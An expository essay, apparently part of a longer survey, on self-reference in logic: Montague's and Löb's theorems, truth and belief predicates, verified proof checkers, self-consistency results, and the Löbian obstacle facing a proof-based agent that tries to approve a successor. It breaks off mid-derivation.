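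However, Perlis objected in *Languages with Self-Reference I* (1985) that a reasoner in a complicated world will make mistakes and must be able to describe them. Suppose it concludes that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, and then learns otherwise. If it just deletes the conclusion, it has no record of the error and cannot learn from it. It needs sentences such as "John has a false belief". With levels, one can state that John has a false belief at level 1, or at level 2, but leaving the level open takes an infinitely long "or". "Ann has no religious beliefs" likewise becomes an infinite list of sentences, one for each level, so nobody could finish asking a program whether they were all true.

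In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a single truth predicate with gaps, so that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. The liar is then not true, but Kripke conceded that the language itself cannot express this. Stating it requires a metalanguage, so in Kripke's words the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us".

### Operators in place of predicates

In modal logic, "Know" is an operator, like "not", that goes directly in front of a sentence, so "Know P" contains the sentence P itself rather than a name for it. M1 to M3 all have modal versions, and the standard modal logics of knowledge are consistent. In their usual form they cannot produce R, because diagonalisation works on names for sentences, which they lack.

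Without names, there is also nothing for a variable to stand for. Bolander's example of what is lost is "agent 1 believes that everything agent 2 knows, agent 1 knows too". With predicates this is an ordinary sentence:

```
Bel1("for all x, Know2(x) → Know1(x)")
```

With operators, "Know x" makes no sense, because x is not a sentence. Operators also interfere with ordinary reasoning about equality. In Perlis's example, Bill and Kathy have the same telephone number, and John believes that Bill's number is 277-1265. Replacing 277-1265 with "Kathy's number" implies that John believes Bill and Kathy share a number, which he may never have suspected. A modal logic needs special rules to prevent this replacement. Treating the belief as a quoted sentence already prevents it, because the number then occurs only inside the sentence's name.

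Perlis then shows that operators can become inconsistent when they regain the missing expressive power. He takes S5, a widely used modal logic of knowledge, and adds a predicate True with a restricted schema that is consistent on its own. "Know True(x)" now makes sense for a variable x, so the logic can again express that one agent knows everything another does. But it can also express "the agent does not know that this sentence is true", and Montague's contradiction returns. This is no objection to modal logic for people who never need to quantify over what agents know, but it shows that the operators are consistent because their expressive power is limited.

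### Restricting the truth schema

The schema that Perlis uses comes from Kripke's ideas and from work on set theory by Paul Gilmore. It keeps one language and one truth predicate:

```
True(P') ↔ P*
```

Here P* is P with each part of the form "not True(Q')" replaced by True("not Q"). If P contains no such part, P* is P, so the ordinary schema holds for "Socrates is mortal". For the liar sentence, the new schema gives True(L') ↔ True("not L"). This means only that L and its negation are either both true or both not true, which is not a contradiction. "John has a false belief" can again be expressed as a single sentence, which says that John believes some x that is not true.

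Under this restriction, the predicate misclassifies L in classical logic. If True(L') holds, L is false, and if it does not hold, L is true. This error seems tolerable for a program that reasons about telephone numbers and birds, as long as its programmers do not rely on the full schema for sentences that deny truth.

Perlis defines belief, Bel(P'), as provability in a given theory, and knowledge, Know(P'), as Bel(P') and True(P'). The two assumptions in the short version of Montague's argument then hold for different predicates. The agent believes every theorem of the given theory, and everything it knows is true, but the theory does not imply that the agent knows every theorem or that all its beliefs are true.

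The definition still excludes some ordinary beliefs. A person with a normal memory of childhood might reasonably believe "if I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one" without believing that they have one. By Löb's theorem, a theory whose Bel means its own provability cannot prove this conditional unless it also proves that the brother exists. Perlis therefore also describes a theory in which Bel does not mean provability and which includes all such conditionals and their converses, such as "if I have an elder brother, then I believe it". This theory is consistent because one can interpret Bel as truth in the original theory. But the conditionals cover only sentences that do not mention belief, so the agent loses most of its ability to reason about its beliefs about beliefs.

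Perlis left open how many of these conditionals a theory can have if it also proves Bel(P') exactly when it proves P. Rosser's predicate shows that it can have some. In a 1-consistent system, the predicate meets this condition, and the system proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in Rosser's sense, then 0 = 1" without proving that 0 = 1. This result helps less with the elder brother example, where the theory can neither prove nor refute that the brother exists.

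Perfect introspection is impossible in any case. Suppose a theory proves Bel(P') for every P that it proves, and "not Bel(P')" for every other P. Let R now mean "I do not believe this sentence", so that R is equivalent to "not Bel(R')". If the theory proves R, it proves both Bel(R') and "not Bel(R')". If it does not prove R, it proves "not Bel(R')", and therefore proves R after all.

### Restricting the axioms about knowledge

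In the late 1980s, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque found another way to keep knowledge as a predicate. They left the language unchanged and restricted the axioms to certain sentences P and Q, which Bolander calls regular. Regular sentences are translations of sentences of modal logic, in which each operator becomes a predicate and the sentence after it becomes a name. In a regular sentence, Know may apply to a quoted regular sentence, but never to a bare variable or to a term that must be computed to find out which sentence it names. With this restriction, M1 to M4 are consistent with arithmetic, and so are Thomason's axioms for belief.

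Many useful sentences are regular, including those stating that an agent knows Mike's telephone number (there is an x for which the agent knows "Mike's number is x") or that agent 1 believes agent 2 is right about when a train leaves. The sentence R still exists, but it is not regular, because in R the predicate applies to a term built by diagonalisation. M1 and M2 therefore do not cover R, and lines 4 and 6 of Montague's derivation fail.

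Bolander proves the result again using logic programs. For every regular sentence P, the program contains a clause "Know(P') if P". Evaluating Know(P') leads to evaluating P, which has one fewer layer of quotation, so the evaluation eventually ends. The program therefore assigns every regular sentence a definite truth value, and all the axioms hold under this assignment. The assignment describes an agent that knows every regular truth. Such an agent is unrealistic, but the assignment is enough to prove consistency. The corresponding clause for the liar would be "L if not L", which no truth value for L satisfies when "if" means "if and only if".

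Under the restriction, sentences that quantify over beliefs, such as "the user believes that the system only utters what it believes", are still grammatical, but the axioms do not apply to them. In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the permitted sentences to include those whose quantifiers range only over regular sentences. Bolander goes a little further and also allows an unrestricted "there is an x that the agent believes", provided that the sentence does not deny the belief in x. For example, the axioms may cover the claim that the agent believes something about love.

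This is close to the limit. Suppose the only sentence on a blackboard is "Some sentence on this blackboard is not true". If the truth schema covers this sentence, it is true exactly when it is not true. "Some regular sentence on this blackboard is not true" causes no contradiction, because it is false when the board has no regular sentences. Perlis's example, "John has a false belief", must likewise become "John has a false belief that is a regular sentence". This covers most of what anyone would want to say about John, but not false beliefs about his beliefs in general.

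### What another agent can prove

One can also represent an agent's beliefs as a theory and use Demonstrate to work out what follows from it. *A Metalogic Programming Approach to Multi-Agent Knowledge and Belief* (Kowalski and Kim, 1991) applies metalogic programming to reasoning about several agents. In *Logic without Model Theory*, Kowalski argues more generally for using named theories instead of possible worlds, the alternative states of affairs that modal logicians usually use to define knowledge.

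The wise men puzzle is a standard test for such methods. In the version in *Another Formalization of the Wise Man Puzzle* (1975), a king paints a white spot on the forehead of each of his wise men. He tells them that at least one spot is white and that any others are black, then asks whether they know their own colour. With two wise men, A and B, each sees only the other's spot. B answers first and says that he does not know, so A can work out that his own spot is white.

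The king's statement gives both men two Horn clauses:

```
K1   White(B) if Black(A)
K2   White(A) if Black(B)
```

A also needs a clause that connects B's knowledge with B's theory:

```
Knows(B, p) if Theory(B, t) and Demonstrate(t, p)
```

The variable t stands for a list of sentences, and p for the name of a sentence. A reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that A's spot is black. B can see it, so B's theory t consists of K1, K2 and the assertion Black(A).
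2. A tries the goal of demonstrating White(B) from t. D2 uses K1 to replace White(B) with Black(A), which matches the assertion. No goals remain, and D1 solves the problem.
3. B would therefore have known that his own spot was white.
4. B said that he did not know. A's spot is therefore not black, so it is white.

The black spot appears only inside t, as a hypothesis about what B would see, so A never has to add it to his own database. A also doesn't need M1, because he relies on what B could infer, not on whether B's beliefs are true. With three wise men, the last one to answer has to consider what the second would have inferred about the first, so the second man's theory must also contain a definition of Demonstrate.

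Predicting that B will say he does not know is harder. A's spot is in fact white, so B's theory contains White(A) instead of Black(A). The goal White(B) then leads to Black(A), which matches nothing, and a search for Black(B) fails immediately. To conclude that B does not know his colour, one has to assume that the theory contains everything relevant that B knows, and treat the failed searches as proof that no derivation exists.

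This works here because the theory is tiny and both searches end. *Axiomatizing Knowledge Using Consistency* (1981) points out that, if knowledge is closed under logical proof, a proof that somebody does not know something is also a proof that what they know is consistent, since an inconsistent theory implies everything. A reasoner can easily prove that B's three clauses are consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove the consistency of a theory as strong as its own.

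### Löb-safe logics

Modal logics are also at risk if their languages contain self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that any logic for human-like agents must allow them. People easily understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". With such sentences, Löb's theorem holds in any logic of belief that meets the three derivability conditions, C1 to C3, with belief in place of provability. Modal logicians call C1 necessitation (the agent believes every theorem of the logic), C2 distribution, and C3 positive introspection (an agent that believes P believes that it believes P).

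Löb's theorem is harmless in a logic of provability, but adding the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction makes the logic inconsistent. By necessitation, the agent believes this axiom. Löb's theorem then implies, as in the proof of Gödel's second theorem, that the agent believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out. The same problem arises for knowledge, because the truth axiom, that whatever the agent knows is true, implies that it never knows a contradiction.

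Ahrenbach finds the dangerous combination in four well-known logics, all of which have distribution and necessitation:

| Logic | Axiom that rules out contradictions | Source of positive introspection |
|---|---|---|
| S5, for knowledge | truth | follows from truth and negative introspection |
| Hintikka's S4, for knowledge | truth | an axiom |
| KD45, for belief | consistency | an axiom |
| Kraus and Lehmann's, for both | truth for knowledge, consistency for belief | follows from other axioms |

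Negative introspection means that if an agent does not know P, it knows that it does not know P. In Kraus and Lehmann's logic, an agent that believes P knows that it believes P. Since the agent also believes whatever it knows, it believes that it believes P.

Ahrenbach recommends giving up both kinds of introspection and keeping the truth and consistency axioms. Dropping the truth axiom instead would allow an agent to know something false, which goes against nearly all of Western philosophy. The two recommended logics have distribution and necessitation for knowledge and belief, and in both the agent believes whatever it knows. They differ in one axiom:

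- **Reasonable Belief.** If the agent believes P, it does not believe that it does not know P.
- **Supported Belief.** If the agent believes P, it does not know that it does not know P.

Ahrenbach rejects an axiom stronger than Supported Belief, under which an agent that believes P also believes that it knows P. Such an agent would be overconfident. Because the agent believes whatever it knows, the axiom would also bring back positive introspection for belief.

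Neither of the recommended logics implies Löb's theorem for belief. For knowledge, however, both keep the truth axiom and necessitation, the two assumptions in Perlis's short version of Montague's argument. Giving up positive introspection does not avoid the contradiction, because the argument does not use it. One cannot simply exclude the argument's self-referential sentence either, since the case for the new logics depends on allowing such sentences.

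Unlike the axioms for knowledge, the axioms for belief (distribution, necessitation and consistency) can hold together even with self-reference, because some Rosser provability predicates satisfy all three. For the knowledge axioms to hold together too, one would have to restrict the truth axiom or necessitation, for example by limiting both to regular sentences.

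## What a system can still establish about itself

By Löb's theorem, a system S proves □P → P only if it proves P, so it has no general guarantee that what it proves is true. Several methods recover part of this guarantee, but each has a drawback.

### Adding the trust as an axiom

Anyone who believes that S is consistent can add this to S as an axiom, written Con(S). Repeating the step gives a progression of systems:

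```
S0 = S
S1 = S0 + Con(S0)
S2 = S1 + Con(S1)
and so on
```

S1 proves that S0 is consistent, but the consistency of S0 does not cover proofs that use the new axiom. By Gödel's second theorem, S1 does not prove its own consistency. S2 proves that S1 is consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency either.

Let Sω be the system with the axioms of all these systems together. By the second theorem, Sω cannot prove its own consistency, even though it has Con(Sn) as an axiom for every n. Every proof in Sω is finite, so it uses only the axioms of some Sn, and Sω can use Con(Sn) to show that this proof does not end in a contradiction. But different proofs may need different axioms, and a formal argument about all proofs can use only finitely many axioms. We can add Con(Sω) as well, which gives Sω+1, and continue in the same way.

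Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939, and Feferman took them further in 1962. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes the later versions as adding a reflection schema for the previous system at each step, instead of a consistency statement. The new system can then infer a statement from a proof that the old system proves it, and can also prove that the old system is consistent, but it still has no such schema for itself.

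Turing showed that a progression can reach any true sentence F of the form "every number passes this test", if the program used to define Sω is chosen to suit F. Such a program lists the axioms of Sω, and many programs produce the same list. Turing's choice amounts to a program that lists the axioms of S0, S1, S2 and so on while it tests 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a number ever fails, the program adds the axiom that the whole system it is listing is consistent. That system would then prove its own consistency, and so be inconsistent. S can prove that a failure would make the listed system inconsistent. The next system in the progression has the axiom that the listed system is consistent, so it proves that no number fails, which is F.

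Nobody can discover F this way, because the program lists the ordinary axioms of Sω only because F is true, and a person who doubts F has the same reason to doubt the new axiom. Feferman showed that, with a strong enough reflection schema, progressions can reach every true sentence of arithmetic, but this also requires picking the right programs.

Diagonalisation makes it possible to write an axiom stating that S, together with that axiom, is consistent. But if S is strong enough for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply, adding the axiom makes the system inconsistent.

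### Verifying a checker from a stronger system

People who use a theorem prover usually worry less about the consistency of its logic than about bugs in the program. They can accept one extra assumption if it lets them verify the program in detail.

In 2006 Harrison did this for the core of HOL Light, a version of HOL with a kernel of about 400 lines, but left out its mechanisms for definitions. He showed that HOL can prove the consistency of a version of HOL that lacks the axiom of infinity, and that HOL with an extra axiom providing a very large type can prove the consistency of HOL itself. In both cases the system giving the proof is stronger than the one it is about, as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires.

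Harrison's proof was about a model of the kernel, and the real program could differ from it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two such gaps in OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. One feature let a program bypass the type system that protects theorems, and another let it edit the text inside a theorem, so that the theorem stated something nobody had proved. Researchers closed these gaps by verifying a kernel written in CakeML, a dialect of ML with a precise definition and a verified compiler. Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, extends the guarantee to a complete version of HOL Light, down to its machine code.

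A consistency proof does not yet let a user pass from "HOL proves P" to P. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), supplied this step. They call the logic being described inner HOL and the logic they work in outer HOL. Outer HOL has a type μ whose elements behave like sets, and they assume that μ is large enough to contain a model of inner HOL. The argument then has two parts:

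1. A soundness theorem states that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, including the one inside μ.
2. For a given sentence P, a program constructs a proof that P is true in that model exactly when P is true outside it. To do this, it copies the objects P refers to into μ. For example, it represents the successor function as a set of pairs.

Together these give "if inner HOL proves P, then P". This is consistent with Löb's theorem because outer HOL has an assumption that inner HOL lacks. The principle does not cover sentences about μ, since μ cannot contain a copy of itself. Inner HOL cannot repeat the argument for a third copy of HOL without a further large type for that copy. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a version that assumes an infinite hierarchy of such types, for verifying programs that replace themselves.

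They reduce their assumption to a familiar one in set theory, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size, larger than that of the whole numbers, that cannot be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If ordinary set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. More recently, *HOL in HOL* (2026) covers machine-checked proofs of soundness, completeness and consistency for HOL with and without infinity.

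For Rocq, the missing assumption is normalisation, which means that every computation with well-typed terms ends. The MetaCoq project, now MetaRocq, describes Rocq's type theory inside Rocq. Its results, as listed in Sozeau's *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), include a realistic type checker and a proof that it is correct and complete. The type checker is also a proof checker, because Rocq checks a proof by checking the type of a term. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes that the project assumes normalisation. Normalisation implies consistency, because a proof of a contradiction would reduce to a simplest form, and no such form exists. By the second theorem, Rocq therefore cannot prove normalisation for its whole logic. In 1997, Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner proved normalisation in Coq for a weaker logic, the Calculus of Constructions, and built a fully certified proof assistant.

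*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that a Lean checker written in Lean can check all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official C++ kernel. Carneiro has begun to prove the checker correct, and the work has already exposed a soundness bug, which is now fixed. Similarly, Harrison mentions that a few errors and obscurities in HOL's logical core came to light when Joakim von Wright defined HOL's notion of proof inside HOL in 1994.

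In July 2026, users found two more bugs in Lean's official kernel. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process. The second, more serious bug led Lean to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" that Ramana Kumar published of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a direct proof of a contradiction, and a fix followed an hour after his report, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but according to Lean's notes, Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a separate bug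 in nanoda.

These faults were in programs rather than in the logic, and a complete verification of the kernel should catch them. But verifying the kernel protects only against errors inside it. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a nonsensical "proof" that Lean marked as correct because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up strings. None of this work gives an independent reason to trust the logic itself. If HOL or Rocq were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that a faulty checker was correct.

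### Trusting one fragment at a time

Without any extra assumption, Peano arithmetic can prove the consistency of large parts of itself. It has infinitely many axioms, because induction is a separate axiom for each formula, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them. Mostowski showed in 1952 that, for each finite set of these axioms, Peano arithmetic proves that the set is consistent.

The proof uses truth predicates that cover only part of the language. Tarski's theorem rules out a definition of truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but for each n, a predicate Trueₙ defines truth for sentences up to complexity n, measured by how deeply "for all" and "there is" alternate. For any finite list of axioms F, some n is large enough to cover them. A proof from F may pass through sentences more complex than the axioms, so one first converts it to a cut-free proof, in which the complexity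 stays within bounds. Peano arithmetic then proves that the axioms in F are true in the sense of Trueₙ, that the rules of inference preserve this kind of truth, and that 0 = 1 does not have it, so F does not prove 0 = 1.

It follows that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent. Otherwise, it would prove its own consistency.

Let F1, F2, F3 and so on be larger and larger finite parts that together include every axiom. A proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic would already be a proof in one of these parts, so if all of them are consistent, the whole system is too. Yet the separate results do not add up to a proof of this. Consider three statements:

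```
A   For each n, Peano arithmetic proves Con(Fn).
B   Peano arithmetic proves "for every n, Con(Fn) is provable".
C   Peano arithmetic proves "for every n, Con(Fn)".
```

By Mostowski's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves Con(Fn), the statement that Fn is consistent, for each of its finite fragments Fn. It also proves that all these separate proofs exist, because it can describe the method that produces them. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the single statement that every Fn is consistent, since that would contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. To prove that statement from the existence of the separate proofs, it would have to infer Con(Fn) from its provability for an unspecified n, which requires reflection. It also cannot combine the separate proofs into one, because they use more and more complex truth predicates as n grows.

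Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. But it can prove that, for every starting number, it has a proof that the sequence reaches 0. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) includes the theorem among the statements that follow this pattern.

### Artemov's case that this is enough

Sergei Artemov argues that Peano arithmetic does prove its own consistency, once we state consistency properly. David Hilbert, whose programme in the 1920s was to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary means, was concerned with actual finite derivations. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, therefore represents consistency as an infinite series of sentences, one for each number n:

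```
n does not code a proof of 0 = 1
```

In Artemov's view, a proof of a series of sentences consists of a program, the selector, that constructs a proof of the nth sentence for any given n, and a single proof, within the system, that the selector always succeeds. Artemov finds such proofs throughout mathematics. For example, to prove that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, one gives a method that works for any two polynomials, calculating the new coefficients and proving the resulting equation.

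For consistency, the selector takes a derivation, finds the complexity n of its most complex formula, and uses Trueₙ to prove that every line is true, so 0 = 1 cannot be one of the lines. Peano arithmetic can prove that this method works for every derivation.

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(S), the formal consistency sentence, expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra, non-standard numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then in any structure where its axioms hold but its consistency sentence fails, the supposed proof of 0 = 1 is coded by a non-standard number, so it is not a finite derivation. Artemov concludes that the sentence is stronger than consistency. But every general statement of arithmetic, including x + y = y + x, covers non-standard numbers in such structures.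 Read as a statement about ordinary whole numbers, the consistency sentence means exactly that no derivation ends in 0 = 1. It is hard to see why consistency alone should be treated differently.

Artemov first made the case in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, replied that similar results were well known, such as that set theory proves the existence of a model for any finite set of its own axioms, and saw no new philosophical insight. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, examined the claim that, for every n, a system proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A modest part of Peano arithmetic proves this claim about every system that contains Robinson arithmetic, even Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. The argument has two cases:

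- If the system is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
- If the system is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and the system can verify this by a finite check.

Artemov answered that this was not the proposal. Heck's argument leads to a selector that checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 and, if it does, uses the contradiction to derive that it doesn't. Artemov now calls such selectors gerrymandered and excludes them by also requiring an informal mathematical proof of consistency, which would fail if the system were inconsistent. The formal version then only confirms that the informal proof uses no principles from outside the system. Artemov points out that the usual view needs a similar judgement, because it has to reject Rosser's predicate as a way of expressing consistency.

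That is a fair comparison, but the assurance still comes from the informal proof, since even an inconsistent system can have the formal part. Grobner extends the formal result to other theories, including set theory, using the kind of selector that Artemov rejects. Grobner concludes that a selector proof is more than a series of separate proofs but always less than a proof of Con(S).

Gadsby shows that a system T has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". If W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every system proves, so T has a selector proof of its own consistency. But if T had a selector proof of the consistency of T + Con(T), then T + Con(T) would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

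Gadsby leaves open whether Artemov has the right notion of consistency, and finds selectors useful for proving that one system is consistent if another is. But the result is a strong objection to selector proofs for a system meant to rely on proofs it has not yet found, because the assurance selector proofs give depends on the consistency in question.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Another way around the second theorem is to weaken S until the theorem no longer applies. From the 1990s on, Dan Willard developed systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. They treat subtraction and division as basic operations and define addition and multiplication from them. Such a system can express that 6 is the product of 2 and 3, but it cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

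Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. The codes of proofs are very large numbers, and the usual proof of the second theorem requires the system to prove that the codes it needs exist. Without a guarantee that products exist, the system cannot always prove this.

Willard could then add the axiom that made S inconsistent, which states that the system, including this axiom, is consistent. Here "consistent" means that no contradiction can be proved by semantic tableaux, a method that breaks sentences into their parts and does not allow intermediate lemmas. Willard proved that the resulting systems are consistent if ordinary arithmetic is. They can also include, in a suitable form, any true statement that every number passes some mechanical test, so they are not weak in every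 respect.

The exception is narrow. According to Willard's survey, *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), two of these systems become inconsistent if one adds the assumption that all products exist, though one of the constructions does allow a version of the floating-point multiplication computers use. Leaving out that assumption is not always enough to avoid the second theorem. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) lists among Willard's results a version of the theorem for systems that can prove that sums always exist, but not that products do.

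These systems take their own consistency as an axiom, so their proof of it is one line long and will not persuade anyone who doubts them. Remarkably, a system can have such an axiom without becoming inconsistent. A reasoner that used such a system could not prove that every calculation involving multiplication has a result.

### Limiting the length of proofs

Real machines can use only proofs of limited length, so it might be enough to trust those. For any fixed k, a consistent S can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof of k symbols or fewer, by checking every text up to that length. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and a limit of 1,000, this means checking about 10^2000 texts. Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs in 1986. As Grobner explains, for Peano arithmetic and set theory their length grows no faster than some fixed power of k, instead of exponentially.

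Let □[k]P mean that P has a proof in S of at most k symbols. S proves □[k]P → P for any given k and P, because a search for such a proof always ends. The same holds for any other procedure that always halts and accepts only theorems. But a reasoner would want a single result that covers every k, with a proof much shorter than the searches it replaces.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that Löb's obstacle then returns. Let p(k) be a sentence that depends on a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on length that grows with k:

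```
If S proves "for all k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)",
then S proves p(k) for all k above some number.
```

The limit f(k) does not have to grow fast. In a proof system that makes proofs easy to check, Critch expects that anything growing faster than the logarithm of k will do. The derivation follows Löb's, with a second limit g(k) that grows more slowly than f(k) but still faster than the logarithm:

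```
1   K(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] K(k) → p(k))      construction of K
2   □[g(k)] K(k) → □[f(k)] p(k)       for large k
3   □[g(k)] K(k) → p(k)               from 2 and the assumption
4   K(k)                              from 3, by the other half of 1
5   □[g(k)] K(k)                      for large k
6   p(k)                              from 3 and 5
```

Line 2 holds because f(k) leaves enough room to combine the proofs that Löb's argument needs. Line 5 holds despite the limit because lines 1 to 4 prove K(k) for all large k at once, and that proof has a fixed length. To get a proof for one value of k, S adds that number to the end. The number of binary digits this takes grows with the logarithm of k, so one million takes 20. For large enough k, the whole proof is therefore shorter than g(k).

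Critch's main example is a program called FairBot. It plays a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot reads the other player's code and searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two copies play each other, each seems to wait for a proof about the other, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument.

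Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the sentence that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof within the limit, then p(k) is true, and S can prove this for all k. By Critch's theorem, S then proves p(k) for all large k. By the same theorem, S cannot prove such a guarantee for sentences it cannot prove. S can still prove the guarantee for one limit and one sentence at a time, but each case requires its own calculation.

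### Assertible instead of true

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, keeps arithmetic at full strength and changes what the system concludes about its theorems. Instead of proving that they are true, it proves that they are assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting them. In mathematics this justification is a proof in the informal sense, not a derivation in a particular system. Weaver's main axioms, with Assert as the predicate, are:

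```
Assert("P and Q")           ↔  Assert(P') and Assert(Q')
Assert("P or Q")            ↔  Assert(P') or Assert(Q')
Assert("for all n, P(n)")   ↔  for all n, Assert("P(n)")
Assert("P → Q")             →  (Assert(P') → Assert(Q'))
P                           →  Assert(P')
```

Weaver leaves out the converse of the last axiom, Assert(P') → P, because it would guarantee that all proofs are valid, including those that use the converse itself.

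Let SA be S with these axioms and one more, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. SA can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Its axioms are assertible and, by the fourth axiom above, inference preserves assertibility, so every line of a proof is assertible.

SA can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. It proves, by Heck's two-case argument, that for every n it has a proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible. The third axiom combines them into one, so it is assertible that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic cannot take the corresponding step for provability. The step is harmless in SA because SA cannot then remove Assert and conclude that it is consistent.

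Weaver also has to give up the classical law of excluded middle for sentences that contain Assert. Let L be a sentence that means "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by the last axiom, which contradicts L. So SA proves "not L". With the missing converse, SA could then prove that L is not assertible. This is L itself, so SA would be inconsistent. Even without the converse, the law of excluded middle, by which L is either assertible or not, would make a contradiction assertible.

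The axioms alone guarantee very little, because they all hold if every sentence counts as assertible. Weaver separately proves that if S is sound, SA never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The consistency of S is not enough. If S is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, then SA proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Anyone who relies on SA's conclusions about itself must therefore already trust S. Weaver proposes that an agent allowed to act on P should also be allowed to act on Assert(P'), so that it can use such conclusions without first deriving P.

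### Confidence instead of proof

A reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences can be confident in itself without proving that it is reliable. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the best-known model of such a reasoner, the logical inductor, in 2016. It works through the consequences of some axioms and updates its probabilities every day. These probabilities can serve as prices for bets that pay out if a sentence is true. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

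*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) includes a theorem about the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to statements about its own probabilities. Suppose it assigns some sentence a probability of 0.65 today. It will then assign a probability close to 1 to the statement that today's probability for that sentence is between 0.6 and 0.7. The theorem applies only if the sentence's probability is not too close to either end of the range, but the required margin shrinks to zero over time.

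That margin keeps self-reference from causing a contradiction. An example is the sentence "today's probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the probability were clearly below 0.5, the sentence would be true, and a trader could profit by buying bets on it. If the probability were clearly above 0.5, the sentence would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. The probability therefore approaches 0.5, and the reasoner never becomes certain whether it is above or below 0.5.

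Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a form of self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least about 0.9, conditional on its giving that sentence a probability above 0.9 at some later date. This resembles the reflection schema, with high probability in place of proof and truth. A logical inductor also comes to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that its axioms lead to no contradiction within any given computable limit on proof length, even a limit that grows very fast with the date. If the axioms are sound, its probability that they are consistent without a length limit converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

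These guarantees hold only in the long run. They include no bound on when the probabilities become reliable, so a logical inductor may be badly wrong about itself on any particular day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.

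## Trusting a successor that uses the same proof procedure

A program that only proves theorems can usually ignore Löb's theorem, because finding a proof of P is enough to establish P. A program that acts on its theorems has to take Löb's theorem into account when it decides whether to let another program act. In a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that does only what it can prove safe. This agent can build a successor that works in exactly the same way, but surprisingly, Löb's theorem prevents it from approving that successor. They called this the Löbian obstacle.

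### An agent that acts only on proof

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two parts. A suggester proposes an action together with a formal proof that the action's expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is at least that of a default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the suggester. If the proof is valid, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it falls back on the default.

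Let Safe(a) mean that action a meets this standard, and let □ again stand for provability in the agent's system, S. For every action a other than the default, the agent's rule is:

```
Do(a) → □Safe(a)
```

Building a successor is an action too, which we can call b. Suppose the successor has the same rule and the same default, and that b has no other effects. Then b is safe if everything the successor does is safe. Writing Do' for what the successor does, the agent would like to reason as follows:

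```
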